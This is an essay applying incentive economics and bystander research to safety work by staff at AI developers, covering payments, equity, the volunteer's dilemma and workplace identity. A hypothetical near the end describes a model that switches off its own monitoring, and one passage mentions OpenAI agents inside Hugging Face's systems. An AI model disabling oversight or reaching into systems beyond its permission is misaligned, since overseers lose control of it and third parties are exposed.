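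Crowding out therefore seems to be a risk in some settings, but a poor general objection to paying people. Displacement, where rewards draw people away from similar unrewarded activities, may be the more common problem. In *Rewarding Altruism*, Lacetera, Macis and Slonim report an experiment with nearly 100,000 people in which rewards increased blood donation but also drew donors to the drives that offered them. IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities* raises the same concern about rewards in general. An AI developer that pays for one kind of safety test might get more of those tests and fewer of other kinds, which is the multitasking problem again.

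The size of the payment also matters, because crowding out appears most often with small payments. A safety prize of a few thousand dollars would be trivial next to the shares many AI researchers hold. Recognition may work better. In *Comparing the effects of non-monetary incentives and monetary incentives on prosocial behavior* (2024), students collecting for charity raised less with a small payment than with none, and the most with a non-monetary reward. A natural equivalent for an engineer would be extra computing time for their next safety project, since it is worth little to someone who doesn't want to do one.

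### When new rules replace voluntary effort

A new formal rule can displace voluntary work much as a payment can. The engineer from the illustration, with a and m both at 4, does 1 unit of voluntary safety work. Suppose her company now requires half a unit of safety tasks. If she was already doing these tasks, she counts them towards her own goal and cuts her voluntary work to half a unit, so the public loses nothing. A requirement of 1.5 units would end her voluntary work but leave the public better protected.

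If an employee considers the required safety tasks useless paperwork, they don't satisfy her concern about safety, and their effect on her voluntary safety work depends on whether she can let output slip. If she can, she takes all the time for the paperwork from output and still does 1 unit of voluntary safety work. But if her manager insists on the usual 3 units of output, 1 unit of paperwork cuts her voluntary safety work to about 0.83 units, and 3 units cut it to about 0.61. A developer that adds safety requirements should therefore relax its output targets at the same time, as Anthropic did when it paused most new features during its spring security push.

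People also learn from rules what their employer considers enough. Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment by Falk and Kosfeld in which people behaved much less generously after the person in charge had ruled out only their most selfish options. Requiring ten tests might likewise discourage employees from running an eleventh. OpenAI's 30-minute deadline applies only to the most severe alerts, and staff could easily conclude that the rest can wait, though there is no public evidence that they have.

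In Bénabou and Tirole's account, social pressure reinforces a rule when people act mainly to avoid shame, but not when they act mainly to gain honour. If nearly every engineer checks doubtful alerts, the few who skip the check look bad, and a rule that gets more people to check makes skipping even more shameful. If only a handful check, they stand out as unusually conscientious. A rule requiring everyone to check removes that distinction, and some of them may lose interest. Rules would therefore be safer for habits that are already common than for rare acts of initiative, although the rare acts are often the ones a developer most wants to spread.

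Some rules support voluntary work by making it easier or less risky. A policy that lets any engineer pause a test run removes much of the risk of pausing one, without requiring anyone to do so. Guaranteed time for self-chosen safety projects and legal protection for staff who report problems help in the same way. The experience in Asnières also suggests that AI developers should explain whom a rule protects and consult the employees who will have to follow it, since they may know better than their managers which checks are useless.

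### Staff who share the mission

An employer may need less incentive pay if its staff share its goals. *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) models organisations with a mission, such as schools and charities, whose staff value success for its own sake. In the model, an employee's effort equals her bonus plus her motivation, so motivation replaces bonus pay one for one.

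Suppose success is worth 0.6 to the employer, and an employee has no attractive job elsewhere. If she doesn't care about the mission, the employer's best bonus is 0.3, and her effort is 0.3. If success is also worth 0.2 to her, the employer's best bonus falls to 0.2 and her effort rises to 0.4. Among organisations with a mission, those paying the smallest bonuses can therefore get the most effort, because they have attracted people who believe in the work.

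This suggests that an AI developer would get more safety work by hiring people with a high *m* and by keeping *a* low. But the employer doesn't set *a* alone. In Besley and Ghatak's model, better pay elsewhere forces a mission-driven employer to offer larger bonuses, and competition for AI talent probably has the same effect. Besley and Ghatak cite American nonprofit hospitals, where top managers' pay became more closely tied to economic performance as managed care increased competition.

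The model also has only one kind of effort. A teacher who believes in her school's mission will try to teach well, but an AI developer's mission usually combines building very capable systems with making them safe. An employee who joined because she thinks advanced AI will cure diseases may be intensely motivated and believe that every delay means more deaths. Her motivation substitutes for a launch bonus but does not increase s. Recruiters who select for belief in the mission need to know whether a candidate believes in building capable systems, making them safe, or both.

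A change of mission reduces effort among staff who joined for the old one. Besley and Ghatak suggest that trustees who guard the mission can help an organisation recruit and keep staff who believe in it. They also warn that a close match between staff and mission makes organisations conservative, because staff resist changes that management wants. That resistance might be useful at an AI developer. Employees who joined Anthropic partly because of its pledge to pause development had a reason to object when the company dropped it, though it is unknown whether anyone worked less hard as a result.

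### What AI developers reward

AI developers publish little about how they decide promotions and bonuses, so it is hard for outsiders to estimate how much safety work counts toward them. At many software companies, candidates for promotion have to describe the projects they completed and the difference they made. Preventing an accident makes a weaker case than launching a product, especially if nobody can show that the accident would have happened without the candidate's work.

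Microsoft, which trains its own models as well as selling OpenAI's, has tried to reward security work, a related kind of prevention. In 2024, after serious intrusions by foreign hackers, it made security a core priority in every employee's performance review. According to a company memo published by The Verge, neglecting security could affect promotions, raises and bonuses. Microsoft also tied part of its senior leaders' pay to security milestones. In the illustration's terms, it introduced a b. Security is relatively easy to reward because a company can count unpatched machines and expired passwords, while nobody has a comparable measure of whether an engineer was curious enough about a model's strange behaviour.

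Managers can reward work that no metric captures. Podsakoff and colleagues found a link between performance ratings and citizenship, meaning voluntary work beyond the job's requirements, which suggests that managers often do this. However, much of that citizenship was helping others. An engineer who fixes a colleague's test is probably rewarded more by her manager than one who asks him to postpone a launch that his bonus depends on. Developers could reduce this conflict of interest by having someone outside the product team assess safety contributions.

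### Equity

Shares probably influence staff at the leading private developers more than annual bonuses do. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year, though senior researchers receive far more than most of their colleagues. Much of this wealth exists only on paper ahead of an expected share listing, and staff know that bad news or a missed launch could reduce what they eventually receive.

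A hypothetical engineer has $3 million of shares in a company worth $500 billion, and she believes a safeguard needs three more weeks of work before a launch. If investors responded to the delay by taking 1% off the company's value, its owners would lose $5 billion between them, and she would lose $30,000. If the delay also delayed the company's stock market listing by three months, and she valued money at 10% less for each year she had to wait, that would cost her roughly another $70,000. These percentages are guesses, and a short delay to one model may not affect the share price at all.

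Defenders of equity reply that it also exposes staff to losses from an accident. Suppose a serious accident would cut the company's value by 30%, or $900,000 for this engineer. If three weeks of work reduce the chance of the accident by 5 percentage points, she saves $45,000 on average, more than the $30,000 she loses through the lower share price. She breaks even at a reduction of about 3.3 points, and a 1-point reduction saves her only $9,000. Equity therefore has an advantage over a launch bonus, which she would keep even if the product failed disastrously a year later. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory supports the reply, because an agent who owns an asset has a reason to look after it.

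The break-even point is the same whether she owns $300,000 or $30 million of shares, because the cost of the delay and the cost of the accident both grow in proportion to her holding. But a larger holding makes both costs larger relative to her personal concern for safety. If she would give up $30,000 to delay the launch for the sake of strangers, she might not give up $300,000.

Owning shares gives employees a financial reason to prevent harm to outsiders only if that harm would hurt the company through lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation. Shares can't fall below zero, so an accident ten times worse than one that ruins the company would cost shareholders no more. Employees may also sell their shares before an accident happens. OpenAI's current and former staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. But selling can also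 help safety work, because an employee with several million dollars in the bank can afford to risk angering her employer.

An employee who has not yet sold her shares may worry more about losing her job than about the share price. Companies usually grant equity over several years, and an employee who leaves forfeits the part she hasn't yet earned, known as unvested equity. If half of the hypothetical engineer's $3 million is unvested and she thinks there is a 5% chance that blocking the launch will get her fired, her expected loss is $75,000. That is two and a half times what she loses from the 1% fall in the company's value. A developer could remove most of this expected loss by letting staff who are dismissed after raising a safety concern keep their grants.

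In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in the company's handling of safety, famously refused to sign, although the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI then dropped the condition and said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Employees who signed to protect their shares had good reason to keep quiet about it, so nobody outside the company can say how many warnings the condition prevented.

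## Why worried employees may leave the work to others

An engineer who is worried about a model, and who has plenty of money and a safe job, can still do nothing because she assumes that one of the forty colleagues who saw the same logs will deal with the problem. If they all assume this, their company neglects a risk that each of them takes seriously.

### The volunteer's dilemma

Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, described this situation as a game. Each of N people decides whether to act without knowing what the others will do. If at least one person acts, everyone receives a benefit b. Anyone who acts loses c, which is smaller than b. Someone who acts therefore ends up with b − c, while someone who doesn't act gets all of b if a colleague does. If nobody acts, everyone gets nothing. At an AI developer, b might be an engineer's relief that somebody has repaired a faulty safeguard,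 and c might be a lost weekend and a manager's annoyance.

Unlike in other social traps, an employee's best choice here depends on what the others do. Acting is best if nobody else will, and holding back is best if somebody else will. The group does best when exactly one person acts, but people in identical positions who haven't talked to each other can't settle who that will be.

Suppose they all abstain with the same probability, q. This is an equilibrium only if acting and abstaining are equally attractive, since otherwise everyone would switch to the better choice. Acting gives b − c for certain. Abstaining gives b if at least one of the other N − 1 people acts, which has probability 1 − q^(N−1). Setting the two equal gives

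b − c = b·(1 − q^(N−1)), so q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1))

The probability that all N people abstain is q^N, or (c/b)^(N/(N−1)). If c is a tenth of b, the results are as follows.

| People who could act | Chance that a given person acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 3 | 68% | 3% |
| 10 | 23% | 8% |
| 100 | 2% | 10% |

In a larger group, each person does less and, more surprisingly, the chance that nobody acts is higher. An employee is indifferent between acting and not acting when the chance that none of her colleagues acts equals c/b, here 10%, however many colleagues she has. With one colleague, her own 90% chance of acting reduces the chance that nobody acts from 10% to 1%. With 99 colleagues, she is so unlikely to act that the chance stays close to 10%.

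The chance of failure depends heavily on how much a person loses by acting. If c is half of b, a group of ten fails 46% of the time. If everyone cared twice as much about the outcome, b would double, and the chance of failure in a large group would roughly halve. Concern therefore helps, but a company can't assume a problem is being handled just because many people are worried about it.

### What experiments found

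Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as Diekmann's model implies. But larger groups were less likely to end up with no volunteer at all, contrary to the model. The economists explain this by assuming that people's choices are partly random. In a large group, a few people will act even when they would expect to do better by leaving it to others, and only one volunteer is needed.

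Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, tested much larger groups. In Amsterdam and Valencia, 648 participants played the game once, with a benefit of €10 and a cost of either €5 or €8. At the lower cost, 31% volunteered in groups of three and 21% in a group of about 100, where the formula gives less than 1%. All twelve groups of 15 had a volunteer, although the formula gives such a group only a 52% chance at the lower cost and 21% at the higher. The failures were in the groups of three, where a third had no volunteer at the lower cost and well over half had none at the higher. She ran only one group of each larger size at each cost, so those results are better evidence of how often individuals volunteer than of how often groups get a volunteer.

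The study closest to a workplace found no effect of group size. Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, hired more than 2,000 people on a German online job platform to check user comments for hate speech. They then asked for one volunteer per team to check 30 more comments. If anyone volunteered, every team member received €0.90. Between 51% and 55% volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. Enjoyment of the task alone doesn't explain this, because only 27% of a comparison group carried on without a bonus. Participants had also noticed the size of their team, which 93% remembered correctly.

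Hillenbrand and colleagues suspect that the purpose of the work made the difference. In a follow-up with 338 people, they told some participants that nobody would use the extra ratings. Of these, 72% volunteered in teams of three and 55% in teams of 30. Among participants told that the ratings mattered, the figures were 73% and 64%, a gap that could be due to chance. This is hopeful for safety work, which has an obvious purpose, but each condition had only about 85 people, and volunteering was still lower in the larger teams.

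Some people also prefer to be the one who helps. In *Let Me, or Let George?*, Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) gave $10 to everyone in a group except one member. Any of the others could give up a small sum so that this member got nearly as much, and the first to volunteer paid. Depending on the cost and on whether the group learned who had paid, between 15% and 36% volunteered immediately, before they could see whether anyone else would. If 15% of engineers are like this, there is about a 20% chance that a group of ten has no such person, and less than a 1% chance for a group of 30.

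These experiments apply best to small, private jobs at an AI developer, such as rerunning a doubtful test, because the participants gave up a few minutes or a few euros and no manager was watching. The game they played also needed only one volunteer. Bergstrom and colleagues warn that eager helpers can't solve a problem that needs widespread participation. For example, an engineer who can report a sandbox flaw on her own probably can't delay a launch by herself.

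### Diffusion of responsibility

Psychologists had studied the same problem before Diekmann formalised it. In 1964 the New York Times reported that 38 neighbours had watched the murder of Kitty Genovese without calling the police. Later research found no evidence of so many passive witnesses, but the story prompted a famous experiment.

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) put students in separate rooms to talk over an intercom. One voice was a recording of someone who mentioned being prone to seizures and later seemed to have one, choking and begging for help. The researchers varied how many other people each student believed were listening.

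| Other listeners | Students | Reported before the fit ended | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| 1 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| 4 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Darley and Latané offered three explanations. People who know that others are present share the responsibility for helping, which Darley and Latané called diffusion of responsibility. They also share any blame for not helping, and they can suppose that somebody is already helping. Many of the students who never left their rooms had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané believed that these students weren't indifferent but were still trying to decide whether to help.

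The victim was more likely to get help than the table suggests, because a larger group has more people who might help. If each of five listeners has a 31% chance of reporting the fit before it ends and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 84%, almost the same as for a single listener. But the larger group was slower to respond. After 45 seconds, a lone listener had about a 50% chance of having reported the fit, while Darley and Latané calculated that a group of five had no chance. At an AI developer too, a late warning may be a more realistic danger than no warning. OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for less than three days, so a warning would have come too late if everyone had waited a week.

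Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) later combined 105 results from more than 7,700 people in *The Bystander-Effect* and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, a modest amount. The effect was weaker when the situation was clearly dangerous and when the bystanders weren't strangers. Colleagues know each other, which should weaken the effect, but the early signs of trouble with a model are rarely as clear as a man choking. Even in the seizure experiment, 20 of 65 students said it had crossed their minds that the fit was fake, and an engineer who sees many false alarms has better reason to doubt a new one.

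Asking employees whether they rely on each other probably won't reveal the problem. The students in the larger groups said they had been aware of the other listeners but that this hadn't affected what they did, although the results showed that it had.

### Misreading silence

Employees can also stay quiet because each believes she is the only one worried. *Pluralistic ignorance* defines the term in its title as the error of holding an opinion and wrongly believing that others hold the opposite one. The social psychologist Floyd Allport developed the idea in the 1920s. The mistake is easy to make because a colleague's silence often does mean that she has no objection.

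Suppose that 70 of 100 engineers think a launch is unsafe, and that each would say so if she believed at least 30 others agreed. Because nobody has spoken, each guesses that only about ten others agree. All 70 therefore keep quiet, and each takes the others' silence as confirmation of her guess.

Here, an employee does nothing because she thinks her colleagues don't care. This is almost the reverse of the volunteer's dilemma, in which she leaves the work to her colleagues because she expects them to care enough to do it. A manager who sees no one volunteering could not tell which of these is the reason, or whether the staff simply aren't worried.

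Company boards, which exist partly to question management, may make the same error. James Westphal and Michael Bednar surveyed outside directors of more than 200 mid-sized American companies and concluded that pluralistic ignorance is one reason boards persist with poor strategies, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review. The magazine also describes a board member at a group called PEERS who finally objected to behaving unlawfully. Several others quickly agreed with her, but the argument that followed was the beginning of the end for the group, so speaking up was painful even though others had silently agreed.

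### Can responsible employees make an irresponsible company?

*Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, an online forum post, applies problems like these to AI developers in the following argument.

1. A company can't lose more than everything it has, so in financial terms bankruptcy and the end of the world are equally bad.
2. A company that cared only about its finances would therefore accept a 10% chance of destroying the world to avoid a certain loss of 20% of its market share.
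3. Virtually all of its employees might prefer to lose the market share.
4. Ordinary features of companies can prevent that preference from deciding what the company does.
5. An AI company can therefore be completely untrustworthy even if everyone who works there is a decent person.

The second step follows from the first, because a 10% chance of losing everything is an average loss of 10%, half the certain loss. But this step describes an imaginary company. The post acknowledges that real companies also respond to their stated mission and their staff's wish to do good, and it does not estimate which influence prevails. The argument depends mostly on the fourth step.

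One mechanism is selective hiring. Suppose the true risk is 10%, but people's estimates vary widely. If the company hires only people whose estimates are low enough to accept, its staff will sincerely believe that the risk is worth taking. The company might also favour people who are too shy to object. No one has to intend any of this, because companies compete, and practices that help profits tend to survive whether or not anybody understands why.

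Another reason is the threat of dismissal. If an engineer refuses to take part in a dangerous launch and the company replaces her with somebody who will, she loses her job and the launch goes ahead. Complying looks rational unless she can coordinate with her colleagues and with the people who might replace her. Unlike in Diekmann's game, one volunteer isn't enough. The post's author concedes that refusing still has some effect, since a replacement takes time to find and is probably less skilled, and advises readers not to comply with things they oppose.

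Companies can also divide information between teams. If recognising a danger requires three facts and a different team knows each one, the danger may go unnoticed. OpenAI's message board is a reasonable example, because responders in July did not know what another team had seen in May.

The most informative objections come from a commenter called leogao, who describes working at OpenAI. leogao calls selective hiring "very real", saying that many people who worry about human extinction refuse to join OpenAI and that those who join often leave, largely because of stress. But leogao doubts that the company compartmentalises information on purpose, saying that teams in a large company don't talk to each other unless somebody works hard to make them, and even then may not change course. leogao also doubts that OpenAI fires people for caring about extinction, and can think of only one arguable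 case. leogao does not mention the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026, whose case the two sides describe very differently.

leogao's more serious challenge is to the third step. By this account, the vast majority of OpenAI's staff don't see extinction from advanced AI as a serious concern, and for most of them the job is just a job. Another commenter was not surprised to hear this but called it "insane", given that the heads of the labs say publicly that they could cause human extinction. leogao replied that few Amazon employees have strong opinions about the future of delivery drones either, and that a company which doubles in size every year can't keep everyone on the same page. This is one person's guess about thousands of colleagues, and it concerns extinction. Staff who shrug at that might still worry about hacking.

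A third commenter thinks many employees know the risk and accept it because they believe that if their company went bankrupt, a less responsible one would gain power. The commenter finds this sensible if the company really would use its power well, but is troubled that people at so many different companies believe this about their own.

These objections don't overturn the conclusion, since a company whose staff have talked themselves out of worrying can be as dangerous as one whose staff are too isolated to act. But they do change what would help, because getting colleagues to coordinate is pointless if few of them are worried. A developer could survey staff anonymously, asking how worried they are about a specific risk, how worried they think their colleagues are, and whether they expect somebody else to deal with it. Low concern would suggest a need for hiring or persuasion. If staff were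 very worried but underestimated their colleagues' concern, that would suggest pluralistic ignorance. Answers to the third question would be the least reliable, given what the students told Darley and Latané.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy for the volunteer's dilemma is to name the person who should act. If she knows that nobody else will, she can no longer hope to get b by waiting. She gets b − c if she acts and nothing if she doesn't. In the seizure experiment, every student who believed that she alone had heard the fit eventually reported it, compared with 62% of those who believed that four others had heard it too. Naming one person also prevents wasted effort. In Hillenbrand and colleagues' teams of 300, about 150 people volunteered for a job that needed one.

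Naming someone responsible turns voluntary work into an assigned duty, which is usually worthwhile for risks the company can foresee. But it doesn't ensure that the person does the job well, and OpenAI's on-call staff in June were already responsible. It might also encourage everyone else to leave safety to the safety team. Darley and Latané tested something similar by telling five students that the other listener was a premedical student who had worked in an emergency ward. All five still reported the fit, but that is a small sample. For risks that nobody has foreseen, a developer could have one person at a time follow up any odd observation that has no obvious owner.

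Small teams are a more doubtful remedy. In Diekmann's model, going from ten people to three cuts the chance of failure from 8% to 3%, but Kopányi-Peuker's small groups failed far more often than her large ones, and team size made no difference to Hillenbrand and colleagues' workers. Smaller teams may respond faster in an emergency, but they have fewer people who might notice a fault, and dividing a company into more teams makes it more likely that each will know only part of a problem.

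It may be better to keep the large group and let its members see what the others are doing. The students in Darley and Latané's experiment had to guess whether anyone had gone for help because they could not hear the others. With a shared list of alerts that shows which ones nobody has picked up, employees don't have to guess. The list should also shorten the wait for a volunteer. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which groups of three had two minutes to find a volunteer. About 84% succeeded, but two-thirds of those did so only in the last moments. Even if employees also waited until the last moment, an early deadline on the list would mean that they volunteered sooner.

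The July 2026 staff letter addressed pluralistic ignorance by making private concern about the pace of AI development public. In theory, this could backfire, because an engineer who learns that 70 colleagues share her worry might be more confident that one of them will act. But Hillenbrand and colleagues found that workers who thought a teammate was more likely to volunteer were more likely to volunteer themselves, even though the extra work earned the team nothing. The researchers suggest that people don't want to look selfish, to themselves or to others. They also acknowledge that they did not vary these beliefs experimentally, so willing people may simply assume others are willing too.

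Publicity seems to increase volunteering most when helping requires little sacrifice. In Bergstrom and colleagues' experiment, telling group members which of them had paid raised the share of immediate volunteers from 22% to 36% when helping cost $1, but only from 15% to 19% when it cost $4. A developer that praises staff for reporting bugs may get more bug reports but no more objections to a launch.

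Employees need a way to act together when an action could harm them personally. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) examines a version of the game in which the loss to each volunteer falls quickly as more people volunteer. If that loss is small enough to begin with, a larger group can be more likely to act than a smaller one. Objecting to a launch probably works this way, since a manager can punish one objector more easily than fifty. Employees could sign a conditional letter, held by someone they trust, that reveals the signatures only once 50 people have signed. Nobody would have to go first, and if only 12 people signed, they would lose very little.

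## Identification with a company, a profession or the public

Engineers are more likely to sign a letter together if they already think of themselves as a group. But each engineer belongs to several groups, including a company, a team and a profession, and these may expect different things from her when a model fails a safety test. Her response may depend on which group she identifies with at the time.

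### What identification means

The psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed social identity theory in the 1970s. According to the theory, people take part of their self-image from the groups they belong to, so they want those groups to compare well with others and tend to favour fellow members. Blake Ashforth and Fred Mael brought the theory into workplace research in 1989. In 1992 they defined organisational identification as "the perception of oneness with or belongingness to an organization", and *Antecedents of Organizational Identification* (2022) still uses that wording. In their questionnaire, employees report whether they say "we" or "they" when they talk about the organisation, and whether criticism of it feels like a personal insult.

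Commitment is an attachment to a company and a wish to stay there, and an employee can have both without seeing the company as part of who she is. *Caring for relations and organizational success* reports that identification correlates more strongly with work beyond the job description, while commitment correlates more strongly with job satisfaction and the intention to stay. Loyalty means standing by the company when that requires sacrifice, which someone might do out of gratitude or because she gave her word. Agreement with a mission is a belief about what should happen, and an engineer who has only that belief should be nearly as pleased if a rival achieves the goal.

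The difference matters most when a company changes course. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development, an engineer who identified with the company might have felt some pressure to see the pledge as a mistake, while one who only agreed with its mission would have found it easier to object.

Identification also has a thinking part and a feeling part, which *Cognitive and Affective Identification* treats separately. A researcher can still think of herself as an OpenAI person during a week when news about the company embarrasses her.

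### Effort that pay does not buy

Akerlof and Kranton (2005) argue in *Identity and the Economics of Organizations* that organisations can change what workers want as well as what they earn, whereas economists usually assume that employers can change only earnings. Their first example is West Point, the US Army's academy, where new cadets have their hair cut off and give up their clothes on the first day, and repeat a salute until they get it exactly right. The Army wants cadets to think of themselves as officers above all else and to feel bad when they fall short of what an officer should be.

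In the model, a worker's satisfaction is

U = ln(y) − e + I − t·|e* − e|

Here y is her income and e her effort. I is what she gains from belonging to her group, e* is the effort an ideal member would make, and t measures how much it hurts to miss that ideal. An insider identifies with the firm and her ideal is to work hard for it, while an outsider's ideal is to do as little as possible. The firm can see whether revenue is high or low but not how hard she works, so it pays her more when revenue is high.

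As an invented example, suppose the effort of hard work lowers a worker's utility by 0.2 more than that of easy work, and hard work raises the chance of high revenue from 40% to 90%. If she has no feelings about the firm, she will work hard only if half the difference in ln(y) between good and bad times is at least 0.2, which means paying her 49% more in good times. Now let t be 0.5. An insider loses 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1, by taking it easy, so she will work hard for a pay gap of 22%. An outsider loses the same 0.1 by working hard and needs a gap of 82%. If t is above 1, an insider works hard even on a flat wage.

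Akerlof and Kranton expect firms to rely on identity where they can't easily observe effort, and much safety work is hard to observe. But insiders try to live up to whatever their group admires. In the earlier illustration, where safety work is s = m/a, identifying with a group that prizes safety raises m, while identifying with a group that prizes launches has much the same effect as raising a. A firm may also still need launch bonuses even if its staff are devoted. Akerlof and Kranton note that if workers can choose among more than two levels of effort, it may be worthwhile for a firm to give insiders stronger incentives.

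Pay can get an employee who doesn't identify with her company to do the work, but she may still act on her resentment. Akerlof and Kranton describe Mike, a steelworker who hated his job and feared losing it. He did the work, but occasionally put a little dent in the steel to see if it would get by. An engineer who resents her employer is unlikely to sabotage a safeguard, but she might skip the last check on it.

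In a 1991 national survey of American employees, 90% said they were proud to work for their organisation and 78% said its values were similar to their own. Akerlof and Kranton point out that the reason isn't clear from these answers. Firms may have shaped their workers' values, workers may have chosen firms that suited them, or workers may have adopted their firm's values to avoid feeling inconsistent. The last possibility would be the most worrying at an AI developer, because employees who have changed their values once to fit their employer's can do it again.

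Supervision affects which group workers identify with. In the model, if a supervisor reports on workers to management, they see the supervisor as part of management and become outsiders. If the supervisor doesn't report on them, or the firm appoints no supervisor, workers identify with their workgroup. Akerlof and Kranton develop this second case in *Identity, Supervision, and Work Groups*. The workgroup's ideal level of effort is lower than the firm wants, but it may be higher than an outsider would make.

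An AI developer that responds to leaks by watching its staff more closely may therefore lose some of the goodwill that voluntary safety work depends on. But a team lead who never reports anything passes on no warnings either. One solution would be for leads to report everything odd that a model did without naming the engineer who made a mistake.

### What the studies found

Employees who identify with their organisation do somewhat more than their jobs require. In *Identifying Organizational Identification as a Basis for Attitudes and Behaviors*, Lee, Park and Koo (2015) pooled earlier studies and found that identification was linked to both required and extra work, more strongly in collectivist cultures than in individualist ones. *Where there is light, there is dark* (2016), a review of the harm that strong identification can do, cites a meta-analysis, evidently theirs, that found average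 correlations of 0.41 with attitudes and 0.29 with behaviour. A correlation of 0.29 means that differences in identification account for about 8% of the differences in behaviour, so other factors such as pay, managers and temperament could explain much of the rest.

In *Associations of employees' identification and citizenship behavior in organization*, Sidorenkov, Borokhovski and Vorontsov (2022) pooled 149 correlations covering 26,963 people and found a moderate positive relationship between identification and extra-role work. They also describe a 2005 analysis by Michael Riketta that covered 96 samples, and they count 72 correlations with extra-role work, from 34 articles, in Lee and colleagues' analysis. Both earlier analyses found that identification was more strongly linked to extra-role work than to required work, as one would expect if identity matters most where an employer can't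 demand the work.

The size of that relationship depended heavily on who rated the employees' extra-role work. In Lee and colleagues' data too, the relationship was stronger when employees rated themselves than when someone else rated them. An employee who thinks of herself as a devoted member of the company will probably also describe herself as helpful.

The link also varies with the kind of extra work. *The predictive power of organizational identification on teachers' organizational citizenship behaviors* found that teachers' identification had a correlation of 0.46 with civic virtue (taking an active part in the organisation's affairs) but only 0.19 with conscientiousness. If engineers are similar, staff who identify strongly with a developer will attend its safety meetings, but perhaps won't be much more likely to recheck a doubtful result. Employees who identify with their organisation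 also seem to speak up more. *Relationship between organizational identification and employee voice* combined 40 studies with conflicting findings and found a positive link overall. However, speaking up can mean suggesting a better tool as well as opposing a launch.

None of these correlations shows that identification causes the extra work. People who often help out may come to feel like insiders, and a good manager could produce both the feeling and the helping. Van Dick, Grojean and colleagues (2006), in *Identity and the extra mile*, found the link in ten samples from different occupations and countries, and also followed employees over time. Following employees can show whether identification or helping came first, but it can't rule out that a good manager produced both.

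Experiments can test whether belonging to a group changes how people treat others, because the researcher creates the group. In *Group Identity and Social Preferences*, Chen and Li (2009) divided participants by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, and let members of each group discuss other paintings. Participants then played games for money with somebody from their own group or the other one. With a partner from their own group, they showed 47% more concern when the partner was earning less than they were, and 93% less envy when the partner was earning more, than with a partner from the other group. They were also 19% more likely to reward a partner from their own group for good behaviour and 13% less likely to punish one for bad behaviour.

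In Tajfel's experiments, participants favoured their own group when its members shared only a taste in painters, and even when they knew the assignment was random. Employees who have spent years working late together before launches ought to form a much stronger bond. But the experiments involved small sums, and participants did not risk their careers by favouring their group.

### Harm done for the company's sake

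People who go easy on members of their own group are poorly suited to reporting safety failures. In *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company*, Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010) studied employees' willingness to do wrong to benefit their employer, such as misrepresenting the truth to make it look good or keeping bad news about its products from customers. In two field studies, employees who identified strongly with the organisation were more willing to do such things if they also believed strongly in returning favours.

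That condition should concern AI developers, because they give their staff a lot to be grateful for. An engineer who has become rich from her company's shares and done the most interesting work of her life there may feel she owes the company some discretion.

The averages in the previous section leave this behaviour out. Sidorenkov and colleagues excluded studies that used a scale of unethical prosocial behaviour because they considered it largely outside the subject of citizenship. That is sensible for a study of citizenship, but it means their moderate positive relationship comes only from the kinds of behaviour that employers welcome. Employees who stay late to help a colleague might also be willing to alter an embarrassing record.

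At an AI developer, the harm would probably start small. An engineer who identifies with her company might dismiss an alarming result as an artefact of the test, or agree to leave it out of the report that accompanies a new model, and sincerely believe she was being fair. But if people at her company regard hiding a result as a betrayal of what it stands for, identifying with the company gives her a reason to publish. Strong identification makes the group's ideal more influential, so a developer should decide what that ideal is before it encourages staff to identify more closely with the company.

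### Five groups and one failed test

Suppose an engineer runs a test that nobody requested, three days before a launch, and finds that the model sometimes switches off its own monitoring. Repeating the test properly would take two weeks. This table shows what theory suggests she might do, depending on which group she identifies with most, but these predictions are not findings.

| Group | What she probably does | How it could go wrong |
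|---|---|---|
| The company | Warns her managers in private and accepts their decision | She helps explain the result away if it would embarrass the company |
| Her team | Works through the weekend with teammates to fix the fault | If the team is responsible for the launch, the result never leaves the team |
| The research profession | Insists on a proper repeat and an accurate write-up | She considers the launch itself somebody else's business |
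| The AI safety community | Presses for a delay and asks people she trusts at other labs for advice | She breaks confidentiality, or overlooks harms that seem too ordinary |
| The public | Asks who could get hurt and whether they could protect themselves | She decides that the public needs the product sooner |

An employee may well identify most strongly with her team. Riketta and Van Dick, in *Foci of attachment in organizations*, found that employees are on average more attached to their workgroup than to the whole organisation. Attachment to the workgroup best predicts outcomes for the workgroup, and attachment to the organisation best predicts outcomes for the organisation. Greco, Porck and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Identification at Work*, compared identification with team, organisation and profession across 483 studies and 179,442 people. Team identification tended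 to be the most important predictor, especially of well-being, but the results for behaviour were less clear. Akerlof and Kranton cite a study of American soldiers in the Second World War, who fought mainly to live up to their combat unit's ideal of a man. Researchers have studied identification with the team less than identification with the organisation. Sidorenkov and Borokhovski (2021), in *Relationships between Employees' Identifications and Citizenship Behavior in Work Groups*, report that of the 149 correlations Sidorenkov and colleagues collected, 112 concerned the organisation and only 20 concerned the workgroup.

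If teams matter this much, a developer should care a lot about which team its safety-minded engineers work in. When an engineer moves from a launch team to a team that tries to break models, her new colleagues will admire her for finding the kind of flaw her old colleagues dreaded. Moving a tester into a product team could have the opposite effect, even though it brings her closer to the decisions.

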